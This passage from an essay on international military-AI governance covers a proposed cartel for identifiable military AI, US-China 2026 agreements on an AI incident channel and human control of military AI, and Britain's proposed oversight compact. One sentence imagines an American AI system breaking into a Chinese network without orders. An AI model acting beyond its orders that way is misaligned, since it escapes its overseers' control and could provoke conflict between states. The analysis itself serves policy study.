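Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should make military AI easy to recognise rather than keep trying to limit AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This let outsiders tell the two apart, although the governments had made the changes for other reasons.

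A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, could deliberately do something similar for AI. Its members might have to put digital identifiers in military AI, run it on separate hardware, and design it so that auditors could follow its decisions. They would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology.

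Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified wood, and the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are large customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies that don't join.

A military identifier can't show that an unmarked system is civilian, so the cartel would need audits to catch cheats, and those audits would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the cartel could hold only if cheating brought a small, brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore make ordinary military competition less secretive, but it wouldn't help much with the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, which gives states the strongest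 reason to attack.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their written statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

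The channel mainly addresses hidden information. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network without orders, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was a mistake. But China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since the United States would say the same about a deliberate attack. The dialogue might also help a little with the problem that intentions change. Patell and Guest argue that regular talks give each side new evidence of what the other wants, and some warning if its assurances have stopped working.

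Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also discussed tariff cuts of roughly $60 billion, which would make peace slightly more valuable to both countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders clearly differed over how far international rules should go.

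The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

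A rule requiring human approval for attacks could reduce the danger of a "flash war" between automated systems. It would be hard to verify, because an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer ordered it. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might also satisfy the rule without adding much judgement.

These agreements do little to limit the power shift, and American policy on chips may be making it larger. BigGo Finance notes that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. If the restrictions slow China's progress, they protect the American lead but also give China reason to expect a larger disadvantage later.

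Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could reduce hidden information if governments accepted them for their most secret projects. The compact is still a proposal, and the topics Britain has listed don't include a limit on how powerful any country's AI may become.
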